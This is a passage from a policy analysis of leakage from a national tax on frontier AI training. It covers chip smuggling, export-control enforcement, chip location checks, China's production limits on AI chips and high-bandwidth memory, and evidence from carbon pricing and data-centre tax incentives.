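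Nvidia told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products makes neither technical nor economic sense, because Nvidia supports only authorised products. This is probably true for an ordinary company that depends on Nvidia's engineers. But a leading Chinese developer has engineers who know the chips well, and Nvidia's basic software is free to download. Without support, such a developer would need longer to find bad cables and badly configured servers at the start of a run, but this probably wouldn't stop the run.

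### Why smuggling matters through rival expansion

An American developer escaping a tax would have almost no reason to use smuggled chips, because it can lawfully take as many chips as it likes to Canada or Norway. Smuggled chips also cost more. At the normal price of about $31,000 a chip, calculated from the Supermicro case, 116,000 chips would cost about $3.6 billion. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, which would add $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion. That increase alone would use up the whole saving in the earlier example, where a developer that moved abroad saved about $1.75 billion over fourteen runs.

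The legal risk of smuggling is worse, because deliberately breaking US export controls can lead to twenty years in prison, and a developer caught doing it could lose its normal supply of chips. An American developer that rents chips abroad does not face this risk, since the limit of 12,000,000 TPP does not apply to it.

Most buyers of smuggled chips are Chinese companies that cannot get enough legally. They would pay smugglers' higher prices whether or not the United States taxed training, so most smuggling is not leakage. A tax could increase smuggling slightly if Chinese developers won customers from taxed American rivals and spent the extra revenue on more chips.

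### Enforcement and location checks

BIS has few people to stop barred developers from renting or smuggling chips. Tan cites Government Accountability Office findings that BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips, even without having to check who rents them. In 2025 it reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Much of the work therefore falls to Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies, which earn money from the sales they are supposed to check.

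The Megaspeed case shows the weakness of leaving enforcement to companies. After Nvidia stopped its own sales, other suppliers could keep selling to Megaspeed until the government acted. A shared list of suspicious buyers, or a faster decision by BIS, might have stopped those sales many months earlier.

Frontier training runs are easier for BIS to detect because they are large. Inspectors would struggle to notice a fifth rack of chips serving a Chinese customer in a hall of several hundred racks, but the reference run needs about 1,600 racks and 230 megawatts. BIS could concentrate on the few dozen foreign sites large enough for such runs and still cover most of the risk at the frontier.

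Location verification could save many of those visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. This timing check can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it would be much less reliable between Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

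Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in late 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. A voluntary system would do little to stop smugglers, who would not install it.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS when they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill has support from both parties, but as of 5 December Congress had passed neither it nor the AI Overwatch Act.

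Even compulsory location checks would have gaps. A chip that stays offline sends no reply, so BIS would know that it was missing but not where it was. The checks also do not show who is using a chip, so they would not catch a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Malaysia. Older chips may not support the checks, in which case most of the chips already in China could not be located this way. But those chips will lose their value for frontier training as runs grow, and a Chinese developer that relied on smuggling would have to replace them with newer ones that had the checks built in.

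## Can China's own chips replace the ones it is denied?

Chinese chips cannot replace American ones for frontier training in 2026, and probably won't before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million this year. The reference run needs only 116,000 Blackwell chips, but a Huawei chip does a small fraction of a Blackwell's work. Half of this year's output also has memory too slow for most training, and Chinese companies need many of the other chips to run finished models. Chinese chips are good enough for smaller training runs, and they let Chinese developers save their American chips for training, but developers from other countries have little reason to use them.

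### Older machines and faulty chips

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, a step called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older machines whose light has a wavelength about fourteen times as long. It can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors.

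SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into Huawei's Ascend AI chips, while TSMC takes about three months with similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

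Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects occur at random:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area of the die)

If 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each, then at the same defect rate only 12% of dies would work at 800 square millimetres, about the largest size a factory can print. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and 18% of those would work. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and 35% would work. SMIC's real yields are not public, but the higher yield of smaller dies is probably why Huawei chose them. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C partly because TSMC made many of them. Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company.

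Even with poor yields, SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can use, because the chip's memory is scarcer. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer fits about 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size. At a 35% yield, about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. A million Ascend 950s would take 40,000 wafers, less than a month of SMIC's 2026 capacity. Ascend chips have to share that capacity with phone processors and chips from rivals such as Cambricon, and Tom's Hardware reports that one of SMIC's main advanced processes is running at over 93% of capacity.

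### The ban on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China from anywhere in the world, and it normally refuses one. The rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack's area, a limit that all HBM then in production exceeded.

Chinese companies prepared by buying about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Most of the stockpile is an older type of HBM that fits the 910C but not the newest Ascends, so Huawei probably still makes the 910C to use it up. Smugglers also bring some HBM into China. Epoch AI estimated the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the estimate highly speculative.

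China's largest memory company, CXMT, has started to make HBM, as has a smaller company called XMC. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the number of wafers CXMT will devote to HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Finished chips lag behind these figures by about five months, and many stacks fail. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, with 96 gigabytes each. That is 23 million gigabytes, about as much memory as the Blackwell chips in a single reference run contain.

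Even this may be too optimistic. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping chips with what it calls its own HBM, but had not named the manufacturer. Prices also point to a shortage. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the Ascend 950DT, its new chip with fast memory. That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026).

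### Dutch and Japanese controls and the MATCH Act

The United States cannot limit Chinese chipmaking by controlling only American machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the best ones. The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's more advanced non-EUV machines since September 2023, and it extended the requirement to two older models a year later. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. By then SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers already had many of the older machines, which they can keep using as long as they can get parts and repairs.

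Allied controls also have gaps. Making HBM requires etching thousands of tiny vertical holes through the memory dies. Epoch AI finds that export controls cover the etching tools of the American company Lam Research but not those of its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. Most equipment for bonding dies together is also uncontrolled.

The MATCH Act, the equipment bill that lawmakers hope to pass alongside the AI Overwatch Act, is meant to close such gaps. As introduced, it would give allied governments a deadline to match American limits on sales and servicing, and apply US law to their companies' machines if they missed it. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December, though McGuire expected it to pass by the end of the year.

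The act could stop SMIC and CXMT from adding production lines or maintaining existing ones, but it would do little about chips already in the factory. It could also damage relations with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies would lose sales in China.

### One year of Huawei's output in reference runs

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 combines three kinds of chip:

| Chip | Number | Memory | Computing power per chip (H100s) |
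|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 0.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | about 0.8 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 |

Together they have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, or 26 times as much.

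The reference run needs about 290,000 H100-equivalents if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Huawei has reported about 30% for a training run on roughly 6,000 Ascends, so the last column uses 30%.

| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Reference runs at once (40% of peak) | Reference runs at once (30% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ascends made in 2026 | 880,000 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Only those with HBM | about 500,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
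| Only those with Chinese HBM | about 120,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The second row is the most useful for judging what China could train with this year's chips. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the user's text, and its memory is only 40% as fast as the 950DT's. Without the 950PRs, one company would need more than three quarters of the year's remaining Ascends to finish a reference run in 100 days.

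A run that used only 950DTs would need about 770,000 of them running at 30% of peak. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that, after allowing for failures and delays, one Nvidia GB300 does as much training as eight to ten Ascends. By that estimate, the run would need about a million 950DTs, three times as many as Huawei is likely to make this year.

Other Chinese companies add to the supply. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports a target of 500,000 for 2026. But Cambricon needs the same scarce HBM and SMIC wafers as Huawei. Developers also can't easily combine different makers' chips in one large training run, because the chips use different software and networks.

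Chinese chip production may not grow as fast as frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. According to the forum post quoted earlier, a 2028 model would take 2 × 10^28 operations to train. Doing that in 100 days would require about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, about six times Huawei's estimated output for the year.

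Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030 in an optimistic case where China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies on top of each other from 2030, which would fit more transistors into each chip without EUV machines. It has started with phone processors, which are smaller and run much cooler than AI chips. It is unknown whether Huawei can do the same with large AI chips at a reasonable yield.

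### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November, puts its computing capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

They used satellite images to estimate each building's power from the size and number of its cooling units. Signs such as moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside, and estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. That equals about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

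Horinger would need about 480 days for the reference run at 30% of peak speed, while Colossus 2 could finish it in less than four weeks at 40%. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so a developer that linked China's largest sites would still have too few chips to finish the run in 100 days.

China has enough electricity to make up for inefficient chips, but it can't get enough of the chips. Horinger's computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 kilowatts, cooling included, in the reference run. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

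DeepSeek plans a site of roughly one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. It intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, mainly to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That many chips would provide about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, which is what Horinger has now, though a one-gigawatt site could run many more chips.

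### Training models and serving them

A claim that a model "runs on Huawei chips" is usually not evidence of how its developer trained it. Serving a model (answering users' queries) often depends on how fast a chip can read from its memory, and Huawei's Ascend chips compare fairly well with Nvidia's on that measure. Training depends more on raw computing speed and on thousands of chips exchanging data without interruption. Cunningham estimates that an Nvidia GB300 is worth about three Ascend 950DTs for serving, but eight to ten for training.

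Huawei supported DeepSeek's V4 model from its release in April 2026, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean later stages such as reinforcement learning, which resemble serving the model to users. Cunningham calculates that the roughly 16,000 Ascends DeepSeek reportedly has could meet its current demand and do much of this later training. He finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words. In December DeepSeek said Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a newer version, but this is also evidence about serving rather than pre-training.

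Huawei had earlier sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and relied more on Chinese chips for serving them, The Straits Times reported.

The best evidence for large-scale training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them without having to go back to an earlier saved version. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, or piece of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the work of training, which is roughly:

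training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Training LongCat on 35 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations, one hundredth as many as the reference run. Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. However, the model performs well below the best American ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a stronger model, and Cunningham estimates training it took only about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. He had to assume that Moonshot trained it on as much text as Meituan used, so the true figure could easily be twice as high. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do a run of that size in about 49 days, though it could take anywhere from 33 to 146 days depending on how well the chips worked together. Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, in October, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for it.

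These models show that a Chinese developer can compete without a training run as large as the reference run, and might be able to do so on Chinese chips. But the developer also needs computing to test designs and train smaller versions, so the final run may use a fifth or less of the project's total. Moonshot still seems to keep its Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

Ascends can increase Chinese training even if nobody trains on them, because using them to serve customers frees American chips for training. Suppose a developer serves its customers on 30,000 Ascend 950DTs instead of 10,000 GB300s. It can then train on the GB300s, which do as much training as 80,000 to 100,000 Ascends would. This only helps a developer that already has access to American chips, whether rented, bought under licence or smuggled.

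### Do the controls slow China or help Huawei?

The United States could sell China more chips and perhaps slow Huawei's growth, or withhold them and give Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang prefers selling. He said it would be "horrible for the US" if DeepSeek moved to Huawei's chips, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Boarding*.

Huang can point to Huawei's growing sales. He says Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen to zero, while Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) describes Chinese chipmakers overtaking Nvidia in China. Money is also reaching suppliers. CXMT's shares rose almost 500% on their first day of trading, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company.

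Huawei's software may improve as well. Chinese chip software was still full of bugs and poorly documented when Epoch AI assessed it. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from years of working with leading developers, who find faults and request changes. Chinese developers will do the same for Huawei if they have to use its Ascend chips.

Supporters of the controls mostly argue that China can't make enough chips. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. That seems overstated, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2028. But no forecast has Huawei growing nearly that fast.

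The chip shortage also appears to affect Chinese developers. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to save computing power for existing ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's chips delayed a DeepSeek model, according to SemiAnalysis. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

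Both sides could be right, because controls on finished chips have different effects from controls on memory and chipmaking machines. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but limits on high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines stop it from making enough chips for them. While Huawei sells everything it can make, additional demand mostly raises prices, so the controls slow China in the short run. Over several years, however, high prices and guaranteed customers could pay for factories that China would otherwise have built later.

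It is hard to say how much later. The Chinese government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, and would probably have supported Huawei anyway. American sales might not have held Huawei back much either. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers would gain all that computing power at once, while Huawei would probably still sell every chip it made.

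### Could a foreign developer train on Chinese chips?

An American developer that switched to Chinese chips to escape a training tax would lose far more than it saved. The reference run would need 770,000 to one million Ascend 950DTs, which would cost $29 billion to $37 billion at $37,000 each. The 116,000 Blackwell chips for the same run cost about $3.6 billion, and moving them to Canada saves about $1.75 billion in tax over fourteen runs. The developer would also have to rewrite much of its software, and training in China would expose its model to the Chinese government.

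In 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could also violate US export controls, according to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*. The department reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary licence. An American company that depends on export licences, or on suppliers that do, would be unlikely to take that risk.

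Developers in other countries have less to fear from US law, and Huawei has been trying to sell to them. In 2025 it offered chips to customers in the Middle East, where Washington was warning companies not to use them, according to Advisor Perspectives. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan for 3,000 Ascend chips. In June 2026 Huawei was considering deploying Ascends in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). These are small deals or early plans. Even if the Malaysian chips were all 910Cs, they would need more than 30 years to complete the reference run.

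Huawei has too few chips to export many. In September it postponed the global launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). On 30 November, however, it began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers through its cloud business. *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. If the chips stay in China, Huawei can sell computing abroad without exporting hardware, and can reassign the chips to Chinese customers when it needs to.

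Southeast Asian data centres could become larger customers for Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS's limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to data centres that receive controlled American chips, so an operator with only Ascends would not need a BIS licence under that rule. It could keep customers such as ByteDance without depending on Nvidia, though it would face the risk that the Commerce Department described in 2025. For now, Huawei cannot supply enough chips to fill such sites. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, exporting a tenth of Huawei's output would supply four to six reference runs at once, though the largest runs will probably be many times bigger by then.

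## How much leakage remains when a tax and controls act together?

A large share of the leakage would probably remain. Chip controls and a shortage of foreign sites can reduce the amount of training that leaves a taxing country, but they reduce the leakage rate much less. That rate is the increase in training abroad divided by the fall at home, and both shrink when less training leaves, so the rate changes slowly. Nobody has measured leakage from a training tax, because no country appears to have one. Hypothetical numbers can still show which factors matter most, and research on carbon prices and data-centre taxes gives some idea of realistic values.

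### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a country does 100 units of frontier training a year, where a unit is a fixed number of computing operations. After it introduces a tax, developers cancel 10 units that are no longer worth the cost and want to move another 30 abroad. If nothing stops them, training falls by 40 units at home and rises by 30 abroad, so leakage is 30/40, or 75%.

Now suppose allied countries have room for only 12 of those units and the Gulf for 8. Developers move 20 units and keep the other 10 at home, where they pay the tax. Leakage is 20/30, or 67%. A third less training leaves the country, but the leakage rate hardly changes.

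If the allies adopt the same tax, developers have no tax reason to move training to those countries. They move 8 units to the Gulf, so leakage is 8/18, or 44%.

The last case adds rival expansion to the second. If untaxed rivals train 3 more units because of the tax, leakage is 23/30, or 77%. That is higher than in the first case, although the controls still keep 10 units at home. With the same rival expansion but no controls, leakage would be 33/40, or 83%.

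| Invented case | Cancelled | Moved | Rival expansion | Left at home | Leakage | Fall in world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing limits moving | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 75% | 10 |
| Allies can host 12 units, the Gulf 8 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 67% | 10 |
| The allies adopt the tax too | 10 | 8 | 0 | 82 | 44% | 10 |
| Allies and Gulf as in the second case, and rivals expand | 10 | 20 | 3 | 70 | 77% | 7 |

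The world total falls by 10 units in each of the first three cases, because relocation only changes where the training happens. The fall equals the cancelled training minus the rival expansion. If a government taxes training to reduce catastrophic risk, limits on relocation therefore do little directly to lower that risk, though they keep more training under the government's oversight. They do more for revenue, since the tax raises about 17% more with 70 units left at home instead of 60.

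For leakage to fall to 25% while developers cancel 10 units, only about 3 units could move abroad. The limits would have to block roughly nine tenths of the moves that developers want to make.

The example assumes that developers who can't move a run do it at home and pay the tax. If they cancelled those 10 units instead, leakage would be 20/40, or 50%, and the world total would fall by 20. At a 20% tax, most developers would probably pay, because going without a new model would cost them far more. A much higher tax would make more of them cancel.

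### Which smuggled and rented chips count

Training abroad counts as leakage only if the tax caused it. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) defines leakage from climate policy the same way, as the change in emissions abroad that the policy causes.

To measure leakage through smuggled and rented chips, analysts would have to estimate how much training rivals would have done on them without the tax. Suppose rivals do 10 units of this training in the year before the tax and 16 in the year after. If it was already growing and would have reached 13 units without the tax, the leakage is 3 units.

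An effect of that size would be very hard to detect in real data, because Epoch AI's high estimate of existing smuggling is more than five times its low one. Analysts might find better evidence by looking for the changes through which a tax would lead rivals to expand, such as customers leaving taxed developers for Chinese ones, or chips becoming cheaper and easier to get after taxed developers ordered fewer.

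Lawful training by an untaxed rival counts in the same way if the tax causes it.

Relocation can also displace training already happening abroad. Suppose 5 of the 20 relocated units take clusters that foreign developers would have used. Training abroad then rises by only 15 units, and leakage is 15/30, or 50%. This displacement is most likely while large clusters are scarce, and it disappears if the foreign developers find other chips.

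### Who levies the tax

The second case in the table is closest to the United States taxing alone. American developers need no licence to take chips to most allied countries, so the limit of 12 units there would come mainly from a shortage of sites. In the Gulf, licences would matter as well.

When allies join, their own training also counts. If they do 20 units and the tax cancels 2, the group's training falls by 20 units, of which 12 are cancelled and 8 move to the Gulf, so leakage is 8/20, or 40%. The result also depends on which allies join, and a country with many empty sites matters more than one with a large economy and no spare power. If half the allied room for relocated training is in countries that stay out, American developers can move 14 units instead of 8. Leakage is then 14/24, or 58%, again ignoring the allies' own training.

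Such a country also gains the most by staying out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists firms relocating to avoid stricter rules among the problems that are harder to solve without international coordination. It also warns that coordination can require long negotiations and leave countries less room to experiment. Long negotiations are a further problem for a training tax because sites in countries that haven't joined keep growing in the meantime.

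The European Union or the United Kingdom would be in a much weaker position if it acted alone in taxing training, because developers could move to the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing. The chip controls would not prevent this, since they do not cover chips delivered to American data centres.

Suppose the EU does 10 units of training, its tax cancels 1, and developers want to move 3. The United States can easily take all 3, so leakage is 3 of the 4 units the EU loses, or 75%. Developers might want to move more than that, because an American company with a European site could train its next model on a cluster it already has at home. If developers moved 6 units, leakage would be 6 of 7, or 86%.

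Rivals could also expand more easily than in the American case, because Europe's main competitors are American developers and no control limits the chips they can install at home. If 3 units move and American developers train 1 unit more because their European rivals pay a tax, leakage is 4/4, or 100%, and the world total does not fall.

The EU could reduce this leakage with a border charge, as it does for carbon in imported steel and cement. The charge would apply to developers that sell models in Europe but train them in countries without the tax. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to document the computing used in training. If the tax on a model would have been $165 million and the developer earned 20% of the model's revenue in Europe, the charge might be $33 million. The developer would then owe the same amount on its European sales wherever it trained the model.

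American retaliation would be the main obstacle to a border charge on models. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* recounts that the United States investigated digital services taxes in the United Kingdom, France and several other countries between 2019 and 2021. It decided on 25% tariffs and then suspended them. Canada has since repealed its digital tax, India has dropped a similar levy, and Italy has agreed to reform its own. A border charge would fall mostly on American companies, so it would probably meet the same response. A tax on training inside Europe might cause less anger, but it would be much easier to avoid.

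### What carbon leakage suggests

Economists have studied leakage for more than twenty years in climate policy, where a carbon price in one region may push factories and their emissions into another. Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of emissions trading, in which companies must hold permits for the carbon they emit. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage averaged 27%, with estimates from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means emissions fall abroad too, for instance because cleaner technology spreads. A training tax could have a similar effect if it led developers to find methods that need fewer operations and rivals copied them, though rivals might use the savings to train larger models.

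At 27% leakage, developers would move fewer than 4 units for every 10 they cancelled, compared with 30 in the invented example without limits. The tax in that example is therefore much easier to escape than a typical carbon price.

There are good reasons to expect more leakage from a tax on AI training than from one on steel or cement. Steel and cement are heavy and cost money to ship back to customers in the taxing country, while a trained model is a file. Electricity may be a closer parallel, since a utility can buy it from a power station in the next state. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 45% leakage for California's carbon market, where electricity imports are the main route.

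As in the example, adding partners reduces leakage in the modelling studies. In the review, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers leakage by about 5 percentage points. In one model, leakage from lost competitiveness is 28% when the EU acts alone and 3% when China joins. Measures such as border charges help less, lowering leakage by about 9 points.

Studies of companies' behaviour have mostly found less leakage than the models. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) may be the most relevant test for relocation, because a company that moves emissions between its own factories is doing much the same as a developer that moves a training run between its own data centres. The study used data from 2007 to 2014 on where multinational companies produced their emissions, to see whether those under the EU's carbon market shifted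 them elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that it found no significant evidence of such a shift.

However, the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits in those years. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, says in its *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026) that such protection and rather low carbon prices can explain why researchers have found little leakage. It adds that physical production sites are hard to relocate. A 20% training tax with no exemptions would be a harsher test. An analysis on VoxEU found, by contrast, that high-emission activity rose outside the EU as regulated industries inside it cut their emissions.

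Low prices do not guarantee low leakage either. Carbon prices in China's pilot markets averaged only about $5 a tonne, yet companies there shifted both investment and emissions to places outside the schemes.

The strongest measured evidence of leakage is in investment. Chen and colleagues found a significant effect on where companies invest, but none on international trade or, on average, on transfers within companies. The effect on investment was larger in industries that can move easily or need less capital. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, estimated how a country's carbon price affects the chance that companies locate production there. They found some leakage, mainly in polluting industries, but a small effect overall. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* reports that the vast majority of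 German companies with foreign operations did not increase their investment outside the EU because of carbon trading.

This pattern fits a training tax, which would also affect new sites long before existing ones. But new investment matters much more in AI than in steel. A steelworks can run for decades, so a shift in new investment only slowly changes where steel is made. Most of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, so a similar shift could move much of the training within two years.

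### What data-centre taxes suggest

American states have competed for data centres with tax breaks for years, which gives researchers some direct evidence of how much taxes affect where companies build. Georgia has exempted large data centres from sales tax on their equipment since 2018. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a study for the state's auditors, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated that the exemption caused 30% of data-centre construction there. A 2022 study had assumed 90%.

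Justice and Shepherd compared states over time, allowing for differences in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They measured data-centre activity by the number of employees, which they estimated from floor space. That measure is weak for this purpose because a building full of AI chips does far more computing per employee than an ordinary data centre.

They also report that companies choosing sites first rule out places prone to natural disasters, then look at infrastructure and above all at the price and supply of electricity. They usually consider taxes only once they have a short list. By that account, a training tax would rarely send a developer to a country with poor power supplies, but it could easily determine whether the developer chooses Ohio or Ontario.

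The 30% figure estimates how much activity a state would lose without the exemption, which corresponds to the fall of 30 or 40 units at home in the invented example. To calculate a leakage rate, researchers would also need to know how much of the lost construction went elsewhere. Between American states, most of it may have. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft by an intern at the American Institute for Economic Research, cites a study by Chirinko and Wilson which found that state investment incentives largely move activity across state lines. It also cites the economist Timothy Bartik's review of 34 estimates for business incentives in general, which gives a central estimate that incentives cause about 12% of the investment they subsidise. A tax can therefore affect a small share of projects and still have a very high leakage rate.

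Two differences make it hard to apply the Georgia result to a national training tax. Moving a project from Georgia to Tennessee is much easier than moving it to Finland, which suggests a smaller response to a national tax. But the training tax would also be much larger than Georgia's sales tax, which could increase the response. If a site for the reference run contained $6 billion of equipment, Georgia's 4% state sales tax would come to $240 million. A 20% training tax on 14 runs at that site would cost about $2.3 billion, nearly ten times as much. Including local sales taxes narrows the gap only slightly.

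Better evidence may come soon. In 2026 about two dozen of the 38 states with data-centre tax incentives were considering rolling them back, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). If some do and others don't, researchers can track the projects planned in both groups. The most useful data would show which projects companies cancelled and which they built elsewhere, measured in megawatts rather than jobs. Researchers would still need to separate training sites from sites that run finished models, which often have to be near users.

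### What the compute-location test can and cannot show

The test described earlier from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* seems close to the question of leakage. In it, a levy on AI value raises the same revenue even as servers leave the country. The country, which could be the United Kingdom, buys AI services from a foreign company, and a tax on the licence fees paid abroad also raises a steady amount, about 3.9% of output.

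The test cannot estimate leakage, meaning how many servers would leave in response to a given tax, because the modeller sets the share of servers that stay at home and companies in the model do not choose where to put them. The model also has no separate training activity, chip licences or limits on what other countries can host. According to the paper, a tax tied to the servers would lose revenue as they left.

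Another experiment in the paper lets the foreign company respond by booking some of its income in a low-tax country. The host's revenue under a combination of taxes then falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. A European government that taxes the use of AI to avoid leakage of training could therefore still lose revenue, because the taxable income may move even if the computing stays where it is. The size of the loss depends on how strongly the company is assumed to respond, an assumption taken from research on multinational companies in general.

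An economic model of AI training would need to include developers that compare the tax they save with the cost and delay of moving, a limit on capacity in each country, and a separate group of untaxed rivals. It could then replace the invented figures of 10, 30, 12 and 8 with estimates. It would also have to let companies act before a tax begins, which *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* leaves out.

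### If the limits change

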